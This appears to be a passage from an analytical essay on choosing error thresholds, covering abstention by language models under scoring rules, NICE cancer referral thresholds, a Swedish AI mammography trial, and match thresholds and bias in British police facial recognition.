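The instructions clearly helped. But a model that answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right would be wrong in less than 30% of its answers, and none of the three models had an error rate that low. Llama's stated confidence was off by 50 points on average, so using it to decide when to answer could hardly have brought the error rate below 30%.

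In a harsher test of GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time to an extreme value. The results suggest that the model wasn't calculating a threshold at all.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Threshold under Kaplan's rule | Share of answers wrong | Share of likely errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47% |
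| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 78% |

To count likely errors, the researchers asked for a best guess whenever the model abstained. Making the penalty for a wrong answer a hundred times as large had no visible effect, though it should have made the model abstain on almost every question it wasn't sure of. The reward for abstaining mattered more. But when abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

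The five principles don't change the payoffs, so under Kaplan's rule they should make no difference. But leaving them out raised the share of wrong answers from 36% to 42%, nearly as much as leaving out the payoffs, which raised it to 43%. The instructions seem to have worked as general encouragement to be careful. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed little, as Kaplan's rule predicts, but the result would be the same if the numbers had little effect on the model's answers.

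Deployers can avoid relying on the model's arithmetic by asking it for a confidence figure and letting software apply the cut-off. Zong and colleagues tried this by keeping each model's most confident answers, up to the number it had given before. The share of wrong answers fell to 32% for GPT-5 mini, stayed about the same for Gemini at 33%, and rose to 57% for Llama. Software applies any threshold exactly, but it can't correct confidence figures that are a poor guide to whether answers are right.

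### Models trained on the target

If instructions are not enough, developers could train models on the scoring rule itself. Earlier researchers did this with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each question, they put a randomly chosen target in the instructions and rewarded the model with the same points that Kalai and colleagues propose. The trained model hallucinated about as often at every target. The researchers thought that training on so many targets at once made the problem too noisy, and others suggested that a single model can't have so many different levels of risk tolerance.

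In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues found a simpler cause in the training arithmetic. The usual method has the model write several replies to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the model learns from signals of +1 and −1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1. The division removes the size of the penalty, which was the only difference between the rewards for one target and another.

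The same thing happens when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The size of the penalty affects the signals only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

That exposed a different problem. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets could dominate the training. Multiplying every reward by 1 − *t* solves this. The reward is then 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, and the threshold is unchanged because the ratio between them is the same. But when the researchers used these smaller rewards from the start, the model couldn't tell the targets apart, so they began with the original rewards and phased in the smaller ones.

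The method partly worked. Averaged over eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% made a small model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the earlier methods hardly changed. But 81% is well short of 90%, and results varied widely between subjects. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below each target from 0 to 90%, then averaged the shortfalls. The figures below are for a larger model with 30 billion parameters.

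| Test | Shortfall after ordinary training | Shortfall after training on targets |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 22.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Knowledge in many fields (AA-Omniscience) | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |
| All eight tests, questions pooled | 4.5 points | 0.1 points |

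In the pooled figure, the model appears to meet its target almost always. On the hard factual questions, only about 8% of which it could answer correctly, it missed the target by nearly as much as before training. It gave fewer wrong answers to these questions after training, but the answers it still gave were no more trustworthy. The pooled figure would badly mislead a deployer whose users mostly ask about obscure facts, just as a test set in which half the claims were fraudulent misled the insurer.

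A shortfall of zero shows only that a model meets its accuracy target on average. Suppose a model with a target of 75% gives 100 answers that are each 95% likely to be right and 50 that are each 50% likely to be right. About 120 of the 150 will be right, or 80%, so the model meets its target. But it should have withheld the 50 doubtful answers, because each has an expected score of −1 under the rule of Kalai and colleagues. A deployer who cares about each user's risk should therefore check the score as well as the accuracy.

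He and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a model to report its confidence as a number and has software apply the target to that number. Their method came closer to the targets at both model sizes but scored higher only with the larger model. However, a deployer can check reported confidence against outcomes and rescale it, as Kumaran and colleagues did with probabilities, an advantage these results don't capture. When a model applies the target internally, the deployer sees only whether the model answered.

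### Who chooses the target

Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the harm a wrong answer would probably do. They consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the people using it, so they would let the targets be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". That is reasonable for a test, which only measures whether a model can follow whatever target it is given. But each target implies a cost ratio, so when people rely on the answers, the deployer has to choose the target rather than leave it arbitrary.

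In an example from Zong and colleagues, someone injured in an accident asks how long they have to file a claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer does 20 units of harm because the person may miss the deadline. If the person has a lawyer to ask, withholding a right answer does only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the person can't afford a lawyer and the deadline may be close, withholding it might do 5 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 20/25, or 80%. Both people ask the same question, and the chatbot may have no information about which one is asking.

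Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. Telling someone that they have one year to file when they have two may only make them hurry, while the opposite mistake could lose them the case. The scoring rule treats both errors alike, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how serious an error is. A deployer could set a higher confidence target for answers that would lead a user to delay.

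Deployers, unlike test designers, can also change the harm done by withholding an answer. If the chatbot gives the number of a free legal helpline when it is uncertain, or passes the question to a person, the user without a lawyer loses less when it doesn't answer. The threshold should then rise towards 95% for both users.

However, writing "95%" in the instructions may not produce that threshold. Curves fitted by Kumaran and colleagues imply that GPT-4o, when told to use a threshold of 90%, would abstain more often than not even on questions where its measured confidence was 100%. To get the threshold that the costs of error imply, a deployer may have to state a quite different number, which it can find only by testing several on questions whose answers it already knows.

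## Cancer referral and screening, where numerical thresholds are accepted

Family doctors in England already work to a published numerical threshold. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, lists symptoms that should lead to an urgent referral. Its committee mostly chose symptoms for which at least 3% of adult patients turn out to have cancer, so doctors can follow the list without calculating anything. For example, they should refer anyone aged 40 or over who is coughing up blood for no known reason. NICE still uses the 3% figure. In April 2026 it advised urgent action on unexplained weight loss from the age of 60, because a study had found a cancer risk of 3% or more in that group.

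A false positive is the referral of someone who doesn't have cancer, and a false negative is a failure to refer someone who does. Under Kaplan's rule, referring patients at a 3% risk of cancer treats a false negative as 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as a false positive. As Tribe insisted, the harm of each error is the difference between its outcome and that of the correct decision. A patient whose doctor doesn't refer her will often come back when the symptoms persist, so the ratio reflects the harm of a later diagnosis, not of a cancer that is never found.

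### How NICE arrived at 3%

NICE explains in the full guideline that its earlier advice had been inconsistent. For bowel cancer, the symptoms that justified a referral ranged from diarrhoea, with a risk below 1%, to iron-deficiency anaemia in men, with a risk above 10%. Few of the old recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%, and the committee wanted a lower figure so that doctors would find more cancers early. It weighed this benefit against the side effects of tests, patients' anxiety and the capacity of clinics. It had no strong economic study to guide it, and settled on 3% as a level that would not overwhelm services. The committee didn't start from a cost ratio, and it defended neither the ratio of 19 implied by a 5% threshold nor the ratio of 32 implied by 3%.

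Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for the 3% threshold. NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* later described the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic, and said stakeholders had found it broadly reasonable.

The exceptions fit Kaplan's rule better than the main figure does. The committee went well below 3% for children because they have more years of life to lose, though it set no number. It also didn't apply the threshold to chest X-rays and blood tests that a family doctor can order, which cost little and do little harm. Its treatment of cancers with a poor prognosis is harder to justify. It kept 3% for them partly because there was little evidence that finding them sooner would help. If finding them sooner does little good, a delayed diagnosis does less harm, and the threshold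 should be higher under Kaplan's rule.

Many patients would prefer a lower threshold. Banks (2014) found that people wanted tests at risks well below those in the UK guidelines of the time. The University of Exeter's *Most patients want cancer testing, even if symptoms are low risk* reported that 3,649 participants, given hypothetical symptoms, chose investigation 88% of the time, with only a slight rise once the risk passed 1%. Acting at 1% implies that missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as making a needless referral. But people choosing for themselves need not consider the delay their test may cause someone else. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* estimated that lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would make only 8% more patients in England eligible for urgent investigation, while lowering it to 1% would more than double the number. A needless referral does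 more harm when clinics are full, so the harm used to set the threshold partly depends on the threshold itself.

A further difficulty is that 3% is an average for everyone with a given symptom. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. About 9% of women with a result of 35 or more have the disease, but the risk at exactly 35 is only 1%. Risk also depends on age. At a result of 38, it is 0.6% for a 45-year-old and 3.1% for a 70-year-old. Kaplan's rule applies to the case at the cut-off, so a deployer can't rely on the average for all flagged cases.

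Nicholson and colleagues would set each threshold by cost-effectiveness, lower for cheap, harmless tests and higher for procedures such as endoscopy. NICE moved some way towards this in its April 2026 update, which introduced separate CA125 cut-offs for each ten-year age band from 50 upwards, based partly on economic evidence.

### Comparing two tests by net benefit

Once doctors have a threshold, they can use it to compare tests. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a method that scores a test by the consequences of acting on its results. For *n* patients and a threshold *p*,

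net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Kaplan's rule can be rearranged as *p*/(1 − *p*) = *A*/*B*, where *A* is the harm of a false positive and *B* is the harm of a false negative. At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 1/9, so the harm of nine needless biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 patients with no needless biopsies.

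Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. One in ten has an aggressive tumour. A second test, here called Test A, detects 40% of these tumours and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Test B, added here for comparison, detects 80% and wrongly flags 40%. The figures below are for 1,000 men.

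| | Test A | Test B | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive cancers found | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Needless biopsies | 90 | 360 | 900 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 men, threshold 3% | 37 | 69 | 72 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 men, threshold 10% | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 men, threshold 20% | 17.5 | −10 | −125 |

Test B finds 40 more cancers than Test A but leads to 270 more needless biopsies, so it is the better test if missing a cancer is more than about seven times as bad as a needless biopsy. If missing a cancer is more than 27 times as bad, neither test is worth using and every man should have a biopsy. A comparison of accuracy alone would favor Test A, which classifies 85% of the men correctly, compared with 62% for Test B.

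A decision curve plots net benefit against every threshold a reasonable person might choose. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, because they think nobody should require a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. If one test is best across the range, doctors can adopt it without agreeing on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. An insurer whose managers disagree about how bad it is to reject an honest claim could compare two fraud models in the same way.

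The method also penalises poor calibration. If a model's estimates were all ten times too low, it would still rank patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

Sometimes doctors can work out the threshold from the effects of treatment. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk at which the drug is worth taking. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

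### The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

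The developers set the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each level, so the score isn't a probability. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the number of cancers that radiologists found at each level among about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
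|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Only 7% of examinations scored 10, but they included 85% of the cancers found. Even among women with this score, about 93% had no cancer that screening detected. The score would be far too weak to justify treatment, but it was a good reason to ask a second radiologist to look.

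*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

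| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Yes |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | No |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | No |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | No |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | No test reported |

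The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. It saved nearly 1,000 hours of reading time if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assumed.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction with AI, but this could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, given the reduction in workload, and the result met that standard. At the rate in the group without AI, 20% more would have meant about 19 additional interval cancers in the AI group. This limit was an openly stated threshold for tolerable error that weighed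 missed cancers against radiologists' time.

The trial tested one AI system at one centre with mostly experienced radiologists, so results may differ in other settings. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reported a smaller gain of 10.4% from a British trial.

### Why the numbers cause less offence

Lawyers object to telling an accused person how much doubt about his guilt a jury may disregard, but NICE openly accepts that 97 in every 100 people urgently referred with a given symptom may not have cancer. It also relies on the kind of bare group statistic that seems inadequate in the prison yard case. Four features of medicine help to explain why people accept this.

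Probably the most important difference between cancer referral and a criminal trial is that the same patient faces both risks. A patient with a worrying symptom may have an unnecessary endoscopy or a late diagnosis, and she can consider which she would rather risk. At trial, a false conviction harms the accused, while a false acquittal mostly harms other people. An insurer's fraud threshold is similar to the trial, since one error harms the customer and the other harms the insurer. Needless cancer referrals also affect other patients, though, by using up appointments they need.

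Doctors also usually find out whether they were right, unlike a court that acquits someone. A biopsy settles most suspicions, and the Swedish researchers followed the women for two years, so they could count many of the cancers that screening had missed. If a deployer never learns which of its decisions were wrong, nobody can check whether its stated threshold has the promised effect.

A positive result leads to another test and carries no penalty. In the Swedish trial, screening found cancer in about 7% of women with the highest AI score, and about 30% of the women radiologists recalled had cancer. Each step required more evidence than the last, and further tests came before any treatment. An insurer is in a similar position if it only asks for photographs, but not if it rejects the claim. A referral can still do harm, and *How GPs communicate the urgent suspected cancer referral pathway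 to patients* notes that doctors have to balance the risk of a late diagnosis against causing anxiety and losing patients' trust.

Finally, the patient can refuse. NICE's guideline is not mandatory, and on prostate cancer it advises doctors to consider the patient's preferences, because many of these tumours grow so slowly that they may never shorten his life. Women could opt out of the Swedish trial, though only 127 of the first 80,160 did.

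### Overdiagnosis and differing preferences

Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, weakens several of these reasons. The patient may have unnecessary surgery, and once she has been treated, nobody can tell what would have happened without treatment. Because the biopsy correctly found cancer, her case is recorded as a success.

The Swedish results leave this possibility open. The AI-supported procedure found 76 more cancers at screening but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of these, which is reassuring because that grade is the least likely to progress.

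Net benefit can't settle the question, because the formula counts every cancer found as a gain. By this measure, AI-supported screening is better at any plausible threshold, since the numbers of false positives are almost equal. But suppose 40 of the 76 additional cancers were harmless, and treating a harmless cancer does as much damage as finding a dangerous one early does good. The extra detections would then do slightly more harm than good.

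People also disagree widely about how many false positives they would accept to save one life. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that participants would accept 205 additional false positives. It cites a study of breast screening in which the figure was about 48, and another in which 37% of women would tolerate 10,000. Some of this variation must come from how researchers asked the question, but no single ratio of false positives to lives saved could represent all these answers.

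Patients do not always understand the choice either. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* reviews a survey of Dutch and Australian women in which at least half said they would always attend screening, even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death it prevented. Only a third could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

The right to refuse is also one-sided. A patient who dreads a biopsy more than the committee assumed can decline a referral at a 3% risk of cancer, but one who wants an urgent scan at 1% has to persuade their doctor to depart from the guideline. The doctor may have good reason to say no if other patients are waiting for the same scanner.

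## The match threshold for face searches by British police

In the Swedish screening trial, a high AI score led only to a second look at the mammogram, and British police say they treat a face match in much the same way. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test describes how a search works. When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a CCTV or doorbell camera, a trained operator can search for the face among the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software scores each photograph's similarity to the picture, called the probe. It then lists the photographs that score above a set number, the match threshold, with the most similar first.

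The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The results count as intelligence, not evidence, so investigators must find other support for a match before acting on it.

A search produces a false positive when it returns somebody although the person in the probe image is not in the database, and a false negative when it misses a person who is in the database. The current software uses thresholds such as 0.8, while its planned replacement gives scores as high as 18,922. Neither number is the probability that two pictures show the same person.

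### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the current software, made by Cognitec. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some pictures imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken with a phone or an ordinary camera. The test database held one custody-style picture of each volunteer and about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

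The researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database. They ran another 3,914 after removing the volunteer's own picture, so that any result would be wrong. With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in all but three of the first group of searches. But it also returned somebody in every search in the second group, which is why a threshold is needed.

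The first three columns below give the laboratory's results. The others show what those results would mean for 10,000 searches, assuming half are for people in the database.

| Match threshold | Right person found | False positive rate | Correct matches | Searches with a false lead | Cost ratio implied by lowering the threshold to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 4,595 | 0 | – |
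| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 4,870 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4,950 | 135 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 4,975 | 655 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 4,990 | 1,630 | 65 |

The ratio in the last column is the number of extra false leads for each extra correct match. Lowering the threshold does more good than harm only if one missed match is worse than that many false leads. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 adds 25 correct matches and 520 false leads, a ratio of about 21. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 is much easier to defend, since it adds 80 correct matches and 125 false leads. The figure of 21 is approximate because the half-point gain in correct matches comes from about 18 of the laboratory's searches.

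Kaplan's rule gives the same answer. Of the 545 results that the lower threshold adds, 25 (4.6%) are right. Acting on a probability that low makes sense only if a false negative is about 21 times as bad as a false positive. As with NICE's 3% figure, the average is misleading, because 88% of all results at 0.75 are right, which hides the low accuracy of the added results.

A ratio of 21 isn't absurd in itself. NICE's threshold implies a ratio of 32, and a false lead that an operator quickly dismisses wastes only a few minutes. But if the lead ends in an arrest, an innocent person spends hours in a cell, and few people would say that failing to identify a shoplifter is 21 times as bad as that. The ratio might be reasonable for a murder investigation or for identifying a dead body, which the Home Office mentions as another use. A single national threshold can't suit all these searches equally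 well.

### Why real searches are harder

The implied ratio also depends on the share of searches that are for people in the database. If that share is only one in ten, there are nine searches with no correct match for each search that has one, and the ratio for lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 rises from 21 to about 187.

The test pictures were also good, with every face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that picture quality can change the scores, so police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the pictures they use. At a threshold where the software finds 97% of people in sharp photographs, it could miss many more in dark CCTV footage.

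False matches also become more likely as the database grows, because each additional photograph is another chance for an innocent person to resemble the suspect. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's. If every comparison carried the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would become about 19% with 19 million, and a rate of 2.7% would become about 94%. Comparisons aren't independent, so these figures are crude, but false positives are probably much more common in a search of the whole database than in the laboratory's tests.

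Figures from police inspectors support the same conclusion. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that UK police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. If half the searches concerned people in the database, at most 50% could have returned the right person, so at least 24%, or about 70,000 searches, must have returned only the wrong people. A false positive rate of 2.7% would be correct only if about three-quarters of the searches concerned people in the database.

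### Unequal errors under one threshold

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% when the probe showed a Black woman and 0.1% when it showed a white woman. The table repeats the cost calculation for each group for lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, again assuming that half of searches concern people in the database.

| Person in the probe | Right person found, 0.85 → 0.80 | False positive rate, 0.85 → 0.80 | Implied cost ratio |
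|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 97.0% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0 |
| White women | 96.8% → 98.6% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Black men | 95.3% → 98.9% | 0.0% → 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Black women | 98.0% → 99.4% | 1.2% → 9.9% | 6 |
| Asian women | 98.8% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 3.0% | 7.5 |
| Asian men | 99.6% → 99.6% | 0.4% → 5.3% | No ratio is high enough |

The overall ratio of 1.6 does not show these differences. For white volunteers, the lower threshold produced more correct matches and almost no additional false leads. For Asian men, it produced false leads and no additional correct matches, so using it would be a mistake however bad a missed match is. The groups were small, with 45 Asian men and 60 Black women, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the difference in false positives between white volunteers and the Asian and Black volunteers was statistically significant, as was the difference between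 Black women and Black men.

The person at risk from a false positive is somebody in the database who looks like the unknown suspect in the probe image, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group. A single threshold for everybody exposes some groups to far more false suspicion than others, because the same score is weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white man.

The test may not give the true size of this gap. Its database had equal numbers from each group, but the arrest figures the laboratory cites include nearly 70 white men for every Black woman. If custody photographs follow a similar pattern, the real database holds many more white men who could be mistaken for one another, which would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

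Police could convert scores into probabilities separately for each group and apply one threshold to the probabilities. Officers would then need a higher score to pursue a Black woman than a white man, and any rule that treats people differently by race and sex is likely to be legally contentious. A higher threshold for everybody is simpler. At 0.85, the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant, and the software still found 97.4% of the people it should have. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all false positives but created a different inequality, because the software then found 98% of the Asian people it should have, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

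### The higher threshold of 2024

Police chiefs briefly raised the threshold, as Wilding and Boffey report from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that an earlier review by the laboratory had found the software was more likely to suggest wrong people when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the decision the following month, after the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

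At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer with a result. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". According to the documents, the higher threshold made the system much fairer but significantly damaged operational effectiveness.

Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time.

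The figures of 56% and 14% can't settle this dispute, because they cover all possible matches, not just correct ones. With the laboratory's photographs, if half of searches were for people in the database, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 would have reduced the share of searches with a result only from 56% to 46%. The fall in practice may have been much larger because the pictures in real searches are so poor that the right person often scores below the higher threshold, which would give the forces a good reason to complain. It is also plausible that most of the results that disappeared were wrong and the higher threshold did what the chiefs intended.

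Police could estimate how often each threshold misses the offender by taking cases in which other evidence later identified that person and checking whether the search would have returned them. If a missed match is 21 times as bad as a false lead, the lower threshold is justified when more than one in 22 of the additional results it returns is correct. Without this check, police can conclude from a drop in leads only that officers have fewer people to investigate.

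The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces now use. But the Home Office had already disclosed that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Keeping the threshold secret also seems to achieve little, since a burglar who wants to avoid a match will cover his face whatever the threshold is.

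In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told her office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Whether a match stays a lead

The Home Office's main defence is that trained people check every result and the software makes no decisions. If so, a false lead does little harm and a low threshold may be reasonable. The APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, criticised the police's use of the system in a statement issued just after the test results came out. The statement, quoted by Gould (2026) in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, said that there was thankfully no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than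 design".

The next month, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and that he had never visited the city where the burglary took place. Officers handcuffed him at the Southampton home he shares with his parents and held him for almost ten hours. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, he is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law.

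Human review of a face match may add little. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police accepts that bias in the software may have led to the arrest, but denies racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. The software had already selected the faces those officers compared for their similarity. When a search covers 19 million photographs, an innocent person on the list will often look a lot like the suspect, so a second judgment of the same resemblance is weak confirmation. As in *People v. Collins*, several innocent people may fit even a rare description when the pool is that large. Evidence of a different kind, such as where the person was that night, is a much better test.

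In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police, reported on how well forces follow the rule. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the search of pictures taken earlier. Some investigators also acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

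The inspectors found further problems that make false leads more likely. Operators uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches. CaraComp adds that police didn't always record their searches, so a person might become a suspect with no record of why. Missing records also make it harder to count the false leads.

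The inspectors did not say that these failures were typical, and Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, welcomed their recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". But even occasional failures affect the choice of threshold. In an invented example, a false lead does 1 unit of harm if an operator rejects it and 500 if it leads to an arrest. If one false lead in a hundred leads to an arrest, the average harm is about 6 units instead of 1. A missed match would then have to do about 125 units of harm, instead of 21, to justify lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75. Police could respond by training investigators better or by raising the threshold.

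### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs and found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no false match scored more than 3,051.

This large improvement shows that much of the conflict between catching suspects and protecting innocent people came from the quality of the software. Thresholds outside the gap still produce errors. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although differences between the ethnic groups weren't statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 96.0% of white men but only 90.2% of Black women. Poorer pictures would tend to lower the scores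 of correct matches, and a database a hundred times larger would raise the highest scores of false matches. If the two sets of scores then overlap, police will again have to choose between missing some suspects and accepting some false matches.

*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, the Home Office's announcement of 4 November 2026, calls the new software "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can start using it from next year. The test supports that description only for good photographs and suitable thresholds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results refers more carefully to settings at which performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. It also says police can consider changing the national settings later "as a matter of operational policy", which is the kind of decision police chiefs made in their 2024 reversal.

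### Live cameras and the planned law

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan faces in the street and software compares them with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it as of March 2026. A false match here can affect a passer-by within seconds.

In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. A higher threshold might not have prevented the match, because close relatives can look very alike. In the Cognitec test, a pair of identical twins scored as high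 against each other as typical correct matches did, and the laboratory left those comparisons out of its false positive rates.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion over where and why they used the cameras and whom they looked for. The High Court rejected the claim in April 2026. It found that the policy limited use to defined situations, set criteria for watchlists and required senior officers to authorise each deployment, so decisions didn't depend on an individual officer's whim.

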